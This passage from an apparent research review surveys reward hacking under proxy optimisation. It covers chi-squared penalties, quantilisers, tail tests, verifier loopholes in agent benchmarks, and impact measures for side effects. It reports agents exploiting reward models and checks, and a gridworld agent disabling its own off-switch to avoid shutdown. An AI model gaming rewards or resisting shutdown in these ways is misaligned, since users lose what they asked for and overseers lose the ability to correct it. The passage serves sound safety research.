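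Fluri's group analyses the worst case and does not calculate how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that basic alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. High regret implies pessimisation only when it exceeds the starting policy's regret.

### Which behaviour to penalise

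Chi-squared divergence detects the rare exploits that a KL penalty can miss when rewards are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, a policy that chose a one-in-a-trillion outcome once per thousand draws had a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the theorem also requires the divergence to cover both how often the agent visits each situation and what it does there. Companies that train chatbots usually penalise only differences in actions. *Correlated Proxies* proves that no penalty on actions alone, however it is scaled, can rule out harm in every environment.

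The proof uses a state that V rewards and U penalises. An agent that leaves it moves permanently to a state that U rewards and V penalises. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the reference policy leaves with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their choices is about 0.004 nats, so the two policies behave almost identically at each step. Yet the share of discounted time that the agent spends in the state that V rewards falls from a half to a third.

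In a simulation of blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step also left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer and stops, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent. The researchers expect the difference to matter once language models act over several turns or use tools.

### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

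*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments in five settings. Three are the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues used, except that in the glucose simulation V is now the patient's health and U prioritises the cost of insulin. The fourth is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered. The fifth is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained against a reward model with 70 million parameters, while a reward model with 8 billion supplies V.

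In each setting, U and V were positively correlated under a sensible reference policy, such as an imitation of human driving. The table gives the median V over five runs for the best version of each penalty. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
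| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | Same as actions | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, V ended below the reference policy's level in all five settings, so these are cases of pessimisation. The language model setting is the most informative, because its proxy was a reward model fitted to preference data rather than a formula designed to go wrong. But that reward model was very small, and companies rarely train without any penalty. In the other four settings, the researchers had adjusted the training so that hacking would occur, so these results are a poor guide to how often it happens.

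The penalty on visits improved on the reference policy in every setting tested. It achieved about 85% of the gain from training on V directly in the traffic and glucose simulations, and about a fifth in the pandemic simulation. The penalty on actions had almost no effect in the pandemic simulation, and it left V slightly below the reference level in the glucose simulation.

The researchers got these figures by trying many penalty weights and reporting the one with the highest V. An engineer who cannot measure V cannot choose a weight that way. The weight recommended in the theorem is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of U, but the researchers tried weights from 1 down to 0.01 times that standard deviation, and lower still for the language model. A multiplier of 0.01 would be high enough for the guarantee only if r were at least 0.99995. Some of the runs may therefore have succeeded more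 because of a good choice of weight than because of the theorem.

They did not train the language model directly on V because they found that, with enough optimisation, it could exploit the larger reward model too.

### Stopping when the path turns

Another approach is to stop optimising before V falls from its peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same visit counts that Skalse and colleagues used to study hackability. The visit counts an agent can achieve form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Average U and average V each rise fastest in a fixed direction through this solid.

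Steepest ascent on U first moves in U's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from V's, V rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in the direction that raises U fastest. V may fall along this new direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how the true goal can rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised. Let x and y be visit counts, neither of them negative, with x + y at most 2. Let the proxy be U = x and the true goal be V = 0.6x + 0.8y, so that their directions are 53 degrees apart. The path starts at x = 0.5 and y = 1, where V is 1.1, and raises x until it reaches the boundary at (1, 1), where V is 1.4. It then follows the boundary, where y falls by one unit for each unit that x rises, and ends at (2, 0), where U is at its maximum and V has fallen to 1.2.

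The gain in U per unit of distance never increases along such a path, and it drops whenever the path turns. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between U and V. The agent should stop when the next step would raise U at less than sin θ times the rate possible without boundaries. In the example, sin θ is 0.8. The relative rate is 1 until the agent reaches the boundary at (1, 1) and would be 0.71 along it, so the agent stops at (1, 1), where V peaks.

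The rule can stop the agent too early because it has to protect every V within the angle θ. If the true goal were instead V = 0.6x − 0.8y, it would also be 53 degrees from U but would rise from −0.2 to 1.2 along the boundary. The agent would still stop at the same point and miss most of the available gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of small simulated worlds, true rewards and proxies. V peaked and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to 44% in a grid where the agent could fall off a cliff. In the random worlds, the median loss was close to zero, and a minority of large losses raised the average. In some runs, stopping early produced more true reward than continuing.

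These experiments do not show how often V ended below its starting level. However, the theorem behind the rule covers any two policies, so one can also use it to compare the end of a path with the start. Going from (0.5, 1) to (2, 0) raises U by 1.5 over a distance of 1.80, a rate of 0.83. Because this rate exceeds 0.8, no V within 53 degrees of U can have ended below its starting level. Someone who wanted only to avoid pessimisation could therefore let this agent run to the end.

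That comparison has the same form as the chi-squared condition. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. Both conditions require the gain in U, divided by the distance moved, to be at least that sine. They measure distance differently: chi-squared divergence counts a change as larger in situations the reference policy rarely visits, whereas Karwowski and colleagues treat all situations alike.

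The angle θ is harder to supply than r, because a sample of the reference policy's behaviour is enough to estimate r, while θ also depends on V in situations that no trusted policy has visited. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the accuracy of the method that learned the reward, or from expert judgements of V. An estimate that is too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but one that is too low can let V fall as far as it would have without the rule. With a limit of 90 degrees, the agent can go straight ahead until it first reaches a face, where it has to stop.

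### Sampling from the top

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for *quantilisers*, which don't need a measure of similarity between U and V. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do in the same position. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

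No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So if C is any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, an action that would destroy something valuable has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen if the base distribution picks it once in a million draws. An average cost of 0.02 can rise to at most 2. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't specify the cost or know that it exists, so they also cover unmentioned features. They also hold when the cost is concentrated among the actions that score highest on U, which the earlier result for independent error doesn't allow.

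Taylor also proves that quantilisation is the best strategy with this kind of limit. If all we know about a cost is that it is never negative, it might come entirely from one action. To guarantee that expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q, the agent must therefore raise no action's probability by more than that factor. Expected U is then highest if the agent gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

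A limit on cost does not by itself keep V from falling. Suppose V = U − C, so the proxy only ever overstates the true goal. Subtracting the base distribution's averages gives

change in V ≥ gain in U − (1/q − 1) × base cost.

Suppose U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the base cost is 0.02. With q = 0.1, V must rise by at least 1.57. With q = 0.01, it must rise by at least 0.69, but with q = 0.001 it could fall by 16.6. Goldilocks' Law established that a helpful level of pressure exists for some suitable proxy. Here we can calculate a level that must help, but only because we know the base cost, and nobody can check the result unless that cost is stated.

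The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilises each decision separately with q = 0.01, a disaster that requires three particular decisions in a row could become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but requires a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

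An older objection to agents that settle for "good enough" results is that building a maximiser and letting it take over is an effective way to get one. For a quantiliser, the probability of this action is at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. If people would almost never do it, the quantiliser will rarely do it either.

The base distribution is difficult to supply, though. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but a very accurate model of one person might put nearly all its probability on a single next action, leaving the agent almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more choice, but some of that choice comes from the model's mistakes, and nobody has any reason to think those are safe.

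### When the reference policy is weak

Both the chi-squared bound and the quantiliser's limit are defined relative to an existing reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the reference policy is close to the best achievable, a policy that meets the chi-squared condition is at least as close. If the reference policy is poor, meeting the condition means little, because the optimised policy can beat the reference policy and still fall short of the baseline value.

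A weak reference policy also makes good behaviour hard to recognise. Chi-squared divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so the bound cannot rule out harm from new behaviour, however good it is. Harm is nearly as hard to rule out for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy is a chess beginner who would find a great move once in 10,000 games, an agent that always plays that move has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the bound would rule out harm only if U rose by 14 standard deviations.

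The bound can miss an improvement even when the agent stays close to the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on both U and V but the bound never rises above zero. At r = 0.5, the paper's construction reduces to three outcomes, each with probability one third under the reference policy.

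| Outcome | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

The agent can replace B with A but cannot affect C. Always choosing A is clearly right, and it raises V by 0.82 standard deviations. But U rises by only 0.41, and it would have to rise by 0.71 to rule out harm. Even the tighter bound allows V to fall by 0.41. Choosing A slightly more often doesn't help, because the gain in U and the distance moved shrink in the same proportion. An agent that maximised the bound would therefore keep choosing B half the time.

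Quantilisers can amplify the reference policy's faults. If the reference policy comes from careful people who cause a certain kind of accident once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. If the policy comes from a model that causes the accident once in a thousand decisions, the limit is one in ten.

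## Can harm to resources outside the objective be detected?

Harm to resources outside the objective can sometimes be detected. The reader who commented on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* guessed that the post's techniques could also find cases where an optimiser takes resources that people live on. The guess is largely right for a resource that people can measure, because the calculations for V work just as well for that resource. The calculations fail when the damaging outcomes are too rare to appear in a sample, when only a stronger optimiser could reach them, or when nobody measures the resource. Impact measures try to avoid needing a list of valued resources by penalising an agent for changing what is possible.

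### Putting the resource in place of V

Let R be the amount of some resource that an outcome leaves for people. It could be clean water or free server time, and U does not mention it. The threshold formula holds for any quantity with a finite average, so

E[R | U ≥ t] − E[R] = Cov(R, 1[U ≥ t]) / P(U ≥ t).

To use it, someone samples outcomes from the reference policy, records U and R for each, and averages R over the top 10% by U, the top 1% and so on. If the average falls as selection tightens, optimising U depletes the resource, at least among outcomes the reference policy can produce. Nobody has to say how much the resource matters compared with everything else in V.

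In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the resource outside the objective was the answer line, which most responses lacked after training. Counting answer lines requires no legal knowledge, and anyone could have checked before training whether the base model's highest-scoring responses lacked them more often than the rest. Two of the researchers' diagnostics required the right answer to every question. One was a running correlation between U and V, which stayed near zero. The other was a "regret gap", which measures how much gains in U exceed gains in V. The regret gap assumes that U and V move together for the first tenth of training, but in this run accuracy had already dropped sharply by then.

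In the skill and consumption model, where U = s + c and V = s − c, we can take the resource R to be −c. U has a correlation of 0.6 with V but −0.45 with R, so selecting on U shrinks the resource from the first step, while V keeps rising until selection reaches about the top 3%. Measuring R separately gives an earlier warning than measuring V, because gains in skill don't offset the loss in R. The eventual size of the loss is much harder to predict.

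| Outcomes kept, by U | Mean consumption, normal | Mean consumption, heavy-tailed | Also top consumers, normal | Also top consumers, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 29% | 29% |
| Top 1% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 10% | 28% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4% | 55% |

The last two columns give the share of these outcomes that are in the same top fraction by consumption. In the top tenth, the harmless and disastrous versions of the model look the same.

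### Tools for the tail

Statisticians have several ways of getting more out of the extremes of a sample.

A *tail index* describes how fast the tail of one quantity's distribution decays. If P(c > x) falls off like x^(−α), the index is α. The Hill estimator takes the k largest values, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the (k+1)th largest, and inverts the result. Its standard error is about α/√k, so with ten tail values and α = 3, the standard error is about 1. Reducing it to 10% of α requires a hundred tail values, which might mean collecting 10,000 outcomes. The estimator assumes a power law and returns a number even when the tail doesn't follow one. For example, it gives an index between 7 and 8 for the top 1% of a large normal sample, whose tail is not a power law.

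If skill and consumption are independent, comparing their tail indices can predict depletion. The theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* then applies with consumption as the error, so if consumption has a sufficiently heavier tail than skill, it accounts for nearly every extreme score. If the two are dependent, comparing their separate tails is not enough to predict depletion.

*Tail dependence* describes how often two quantities are extreme together. It is the limit of the percentages in the last two columns of the table as the fraction approaches zero. The limit is 0 with normal consumption and 1 with heavy-tailed consumption, although the correlation between U and consumption is the same in both. Estimating it requires enough paired measurements of U and the resource to count joint extremes. Nobody can observe the limit directly, and it can't be inferred from the percentages at 10%.

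A method that Heffernan and Tawn proposed in 2004 goes further and extrapolates. In a common version, the analyst first rescales U and consumption so that both have exponential tails, then fits a formula to the outcomes where the rescaled score u is above a high threshold:

rescaled consumption = a · u + u^b · Z.

Here a lies between −1 and 1, b is below 1, and Z is a random remainder whose distribution does not depend on u. With estimates of a, b and Z, the analyst can simulate outcomes at scores higher than any in the sample and average the resource over them, which gives the quantity we want. But this assumes that the relationship just above the threshold also holds at higher scores, and in the skill model it does not. A model fitted to the top tenth of outcomes would mostly reflect those that scored well through skill, but it would be used to predict the resource in higher-scoring outcomes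 that rely on consumption.

### When the sample misses the tail

If consumption c is heavy-tailed, the chance that it exceeds 4 (eight standard deviations) is about 4 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 outcomes has a two in three chance of containing no such case, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 7,400 outcomes. In the sample of 1,000, the correlation between U and V will still be about 0.6. The ten highest scorers will have a mean consumption of about 0.9, against 0.6 if consumption were normal, but ten values are too few to distinguish the two. Tail dependence is little better, since we would expect about three of those ten to be top consumers if consumption is heavy-tailed and about one if it is normal.

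If a disaster never occurs in N independent samples, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Keeping only the top fraction q, as a quantiliser does, multiplies any outcome's probability by at most 1/q, so the limit after selection is about 3/(Nq). With 1,000 disaster-free samples and the top 1%, that limit is 30%, which is too high to be useful. Lowering it to 1% takes 30,000 samples.

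More samples from the reference policy can't reveal outcomes that it never produces. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, the behaviour of the smaller neural networks gave no sign that a larger one would park the car on the slip road. A tail estimate can extrapolate to more of the same behaviour, but it can't predict a new kind. Testing a series of increasingly capable optimisers would reduce this problem, though each new optimiser could still behave in a way that the previous one couldn't.

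Nobody can calculate a covariance for a resource that hasn't been recorded. Recording broad quantities such as energy, water, land and money would catch some losses that nobody thought of, because much of what people value depends on them. But testing many resources produces false alarms. If someone tests a hundred unaffected resources at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to be in danger.

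### Unrequested changes that leave the score alone

Tail tests look for harm that raises U. An agent can also do harm that does not affect U, and recent work on software agents has found cases. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines two benchmarks that use automatic checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task. Developers also use these checks as rewards in training. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from colleagues who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. If the agent sends a colleague the same request twice, the run still passes.

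Abrich repeated the last step of a correct solution in 48 AppWorld tasks. In six tasks, three involving payments and three involving a song queue, the repeat changed the stored data and still passed the task's check. In WorkArena, where agents fill in business forms, Abrich also filled in a field that nobody had asked for. All 36 valid test runs with this error passed a check made after submission. Abrich wrote these errors by hand after reading the checking code, so the counts do not show how often agents make them.

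The duplicate request gets the same maximum reward as the correct run, so comparing scores can't reveal it, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. The duplicate does show up in the saved data, and an added rule about the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. But when Abrich applied the new rules to 13 earlier agent runs that had passed, the rules also accepted one in which the agent had started playing music without being asked. They missed it because a check on the final state covers only the changes that somebody thought to include.

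### Penalising lost options

Impact measures penalise an agent for closing off possibilities, on the assumption that most harm to things people value also closes off possibilities. Breaking a vase, for example, removes the option of putting flowers in it. The penalty can therefore apply whether or not anyone has listed the vase as something to protect.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define how reachable one state is from another. If the quickest route from x to y takes n steps, the reachability of y is γ^n, where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1, and it is zero if there is no route. (With chance events, it is the highest average of γ^n that any policy achieves.) The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

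penalty = average over all states y of max(reachability of y from the baseline − reachability of y from the current state, 0).

The agent maximises U minus β times this penalty.

In the Box gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back, but then ends up on the other side of it. Neither push is fully reversible. An older kind of penalty, which measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is therefore at its maximum of 1 for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

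Suppose, using invented numbers, that the box could stand on ten squares and that relative reachability counts only the box's position, with γ = 1. After the push to the right, the agent can still move the box to eight of the ten squares, so the penalty is 0.2. In the corner, the box can occupy only one square, so the penalty is 0.9. If the longer route takes two extra steps and loses one point for each, the agent prefers it when the difference in weighted penalties, 0.7β, is greater than 2, which means β is above about 2.9. With β = 1, the agent would still push the box into the corner.

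So the weight matters, and someone has to choose it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. A designer who cannot measure V can't choose the weight this way.

### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with *attainable utility*, which is the most reward the agent could still collect if it switched to some other goal. The designer supplies a set of these other goals as auxiliary reward functions. Write Q_i(s, a) for the attainable utility of goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. Under *attainable utility preservation*, the agent's reward for each action is

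U(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The numerator is the total change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator puts that change on a standard scale, and λ is the weight on the fraction. For example, an action that ends the episode reduces every Q_i to zero, so the fraction equals 1. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, the agent nets 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the paper's default of λ = 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

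The auxiliary goals can be random because, Turner and colleagues argue, an agent's ability to achieve one goal usually correlates with its ability to achieve many others. Spilt paint, for example, is a problem for anyone who wants a clean floor, whatever else they want. In their gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects that none of the functions described. A designer can also start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job, without measuring V.

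The full method passed all five of the researchers' gridworld tests. An agent with no penalty failed three, and relative reachability failed two. The researchers attributed relative reachability's failures to its baseline and its treatment of gains, and expected it to pass all five if it made the same choices as the full method.

Whether a penalty counts gains as well as losses matters for detecting the harm that people fear most, an agent seizing power. Both penalties measure what the *agent* can do, not what people can do. If an agent takes over a hospital's servers and could hand them back, a penalty on losses alone would ignore the takeover, because the agent has lost no options. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, so it penalises an agent for acquiring power that it does not have by default. In one of the gridworlds, an agent that could disable its own off-switch did so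 when the penalty covered only losses, since avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) avoids this problem by penalising only negative changes, but that again leaves gains in power unpenalised.

### Compared with what?

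An impact penalty needs a baseline, and a bad choice can create harm that an agent with no penalty would not have caused.

The obvious baseline for the penalty is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The customer will eat the dish, which is irreversible, so a penalty relative to the starting state gives the agent an incentive to take it away. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, agents with no penalty averaged 0.8. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with this baseline.

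The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Marklund and colleagues use the same course of events to define baseline value. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase survives. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Agents with no penalty scored 0.98 on this task, while agents penalised using discounted relative reachability and this baseline scored 0.

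The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

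In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, its attainable utility is 250 if it disables the switch at the first step and 249 if it does nothing for that step, because it could still disable the switch at the next. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would make it 250. To correct this, Turner and colleagues simulate what follows if the agent does nothing after either choice, and compare the results. The agent stays on if it first disabled the switch and is shut down if it didn't.

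In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a case that these simulations do not fix. An agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing more, so it gets no reward for closing the door, although we want it to offset the effect of opening it.

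They recommend returning to the inaction baseline, measured from the start, and relying on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, rather than for rescuing it, has no reason to put the vase back. They argue that this is a reasonable thing to ask of a designer, who only has to specify what the agent should do rather than the endless list of things it shouldn't. This approach depends on the designer noticing which effects are part of the task.

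"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For a car on a winding road, taking no action means a crash, so an agent with a stepwise baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be chosen. If the agent would need n steps to reach that state from its current one, and an imaginary agent that had done nothing so far would need n′, the reward for the task is γ^max(n, n′). The agent receives the average reward over all tasks, multiplied by a weight.

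Let γ = 0.99, and consider a task involving the vase, which the idle agent could finish in 10 steps. An agent that can also finish it in 10 steps earns 0.90, one that needs 20 steps earns 0.82, and one that has broken the vase earns nothing. If the task involves sushi that the customer will have eaten, the idle agent could never finish it, so n′ is infinite and the reward is zero whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking the sushi.

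This removes the incentive to interfere because max(n, n′) is never less than n′, so no behaviour can receive more than γ^n′ on any task, and doing nothing receives exactly that. The proof covers only deterministic environments. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should leave the visitor alone in the cases where the vase would be knocked over and protect the vase in the rest. To do that, the agent must know which case has occurred, and the researchers were unsure how to arrange this outside a simulation.

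An exact version of the method avoided every side effect in the small gridworlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory in the largest gridworld, which had three boxes and three coins. There, an agent using a neural network to approximate the reward caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without that reward. Designers can choose the reward's weight without knowing V by taking the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task.

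### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impractical beyond tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game set in Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Agents earn points for creating or removing certain patterns. The game also measures how much they damage other patterns, but this damage doesn't affect their reward. Ordinary agents scored well and did a lot of damage.

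Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration. The table compares their results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty |
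|---|---|---|
| Add patterns, few bystanders | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Add patterns, more bystanders | Lower | 63% |
| Add patterns, with cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% |

This was the first sign that such a penalty could work in a world with billions of states. The penalty reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them, and the improvement was small in one task. Penalising any change from the starting state did as well or better on side effects in three of the tasks, but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, an agent trained with this simpler penalty usually earned nothing. The researchers tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

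These experiments are six years old, and research on language-model agents has mostly taken a different approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly studied these agents' side effects at evaluation time, for example by letting them use simulated tools and looking for risky actions. One exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which replaces the Q-values in attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs. It does this with conformal methods, which tune a threshold according to the errors observed so far, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This solves the problem of setting λ, but the guarantee depends on some signal of which outcomes are undesirable, so the rate doesn't include harm that nobody notices.

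### Reading preferences from the present state

Impact penalties treat all lost options alike, including those that people would gladly give up. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, which infers preferences from the state of the world, can distinguish some of these from options that people want to keep.

Their test with a toy train shows the difference. The train periodically needs a new battery, batteries are scarce, and the robot's instructions mention only a purple door. When the robot arrives, one of two batteries is missing and the train is running. The algorithm inferred that Alice, who lives there, had used a battery because she wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the other one. A robot using relative reachability let the train stop, because using up a battery is irreversible. In another room, the robot had no instructions, but the algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket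 that Alice wanted apples picked.

The results were reversed for the vase far from Alice's route. The robot broke it under Shah and colleagues' algorithm but left it intact under relative reachability. The two approaches fail in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. A penalty could protect whatever the evidence doesn't cover, with exceptions where people's past behaviour shows that they want something changed.

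In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suspected that Shah's method would lead to interference in a changing world, because it takes its evidence from the starting state. It did not interfere in a test with a moving train. A robot that penalised any change from the starting state broke the train to keep it in place, but Shah's algorithm inferred that the train's position did not matter to Alice. However, this was an easy test, because a train going round a track never changes anything permanently.

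*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the idea to simulated robots by sampling backwards in time from an observed state. Its method learned to run fairly well from a few states of a running robot. The method still needed a simulator, and the paper says that such information cannot completely replace other supervision. Nobody has a simulator of how people brought the real world to its present state. Even a perfect one would not help with things that nobody had to work for, such as breathable air.

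### The tools compared

The table includes two tools that limit harm instead of detecting it, the chi-squared bound and the quantiliser.

| Tool | What people must supply | What it can flag or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average resource among high-U outcomes | Measurements of the resource, and a large sample from the reference policy | Depletion that goes with high U | Outcomes too rare or too new to be in the sample |
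| Tail index | About a hundred extreme values of each quantity | Scores that one enormous quantity could dominate | Harm that comes from dependence between quantities |
| Tail dependence and conditional extremes | Paired extremes of U and the resource | Extreme scores that go with extreme losses | Any change in the relationship beyond the sample |
| Running correlation of U and V | V for each output during training | Gains in U without gains in V | Whatever the measure of V leaves out |
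| Check of the final state | A record of changes, and a correct solution to compare it with | Unrequested changes, even if U is unaffected | Changes outside the record or the rules |
| Chi-squared bound | The correlation of U and V under the reference policy | Policies that cannot have lowered V | Most policies under strong pressure, which it can't clear |
| Quantiliser | A base distribution of acceptable actions | The increase in any cost, named or not | Costs that are already common in the base distribution |
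| Relative reachability | A model of the world, a baseline and a weight | Lasting loss of options | Seizures that the agent could reverse |
| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary goals, a "do nothing" action and a weight | Large changes in what the agent can achieve | Harm to people that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged |
| Future-task reward | Possible future tasks, a baseline policy and a weight | Loss of tasks that would have been possible by default | Harm that affects none of those tasks |
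| Preferences from the present state | A model of the world and of past human behaviour | Damage to things people took trouble over | Things nobody ever had to protect |
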